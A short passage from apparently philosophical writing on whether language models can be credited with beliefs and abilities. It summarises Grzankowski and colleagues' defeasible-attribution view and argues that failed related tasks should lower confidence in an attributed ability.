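Grzankowski and colleagues defend a view that test results could count against. They think we can reasonably credit language models with some mental states, such as beliefs, until we find evidence against it. As an example of when to withdraw that credit, they mention someone taken in by ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot. They also argue that crediting a model with an ability is informative because it predicts success on related tasks. Anyone who accepts this argument has to become less confident that the model has the ability when it fails at those tasks, unless something else explains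 the failures equally well.
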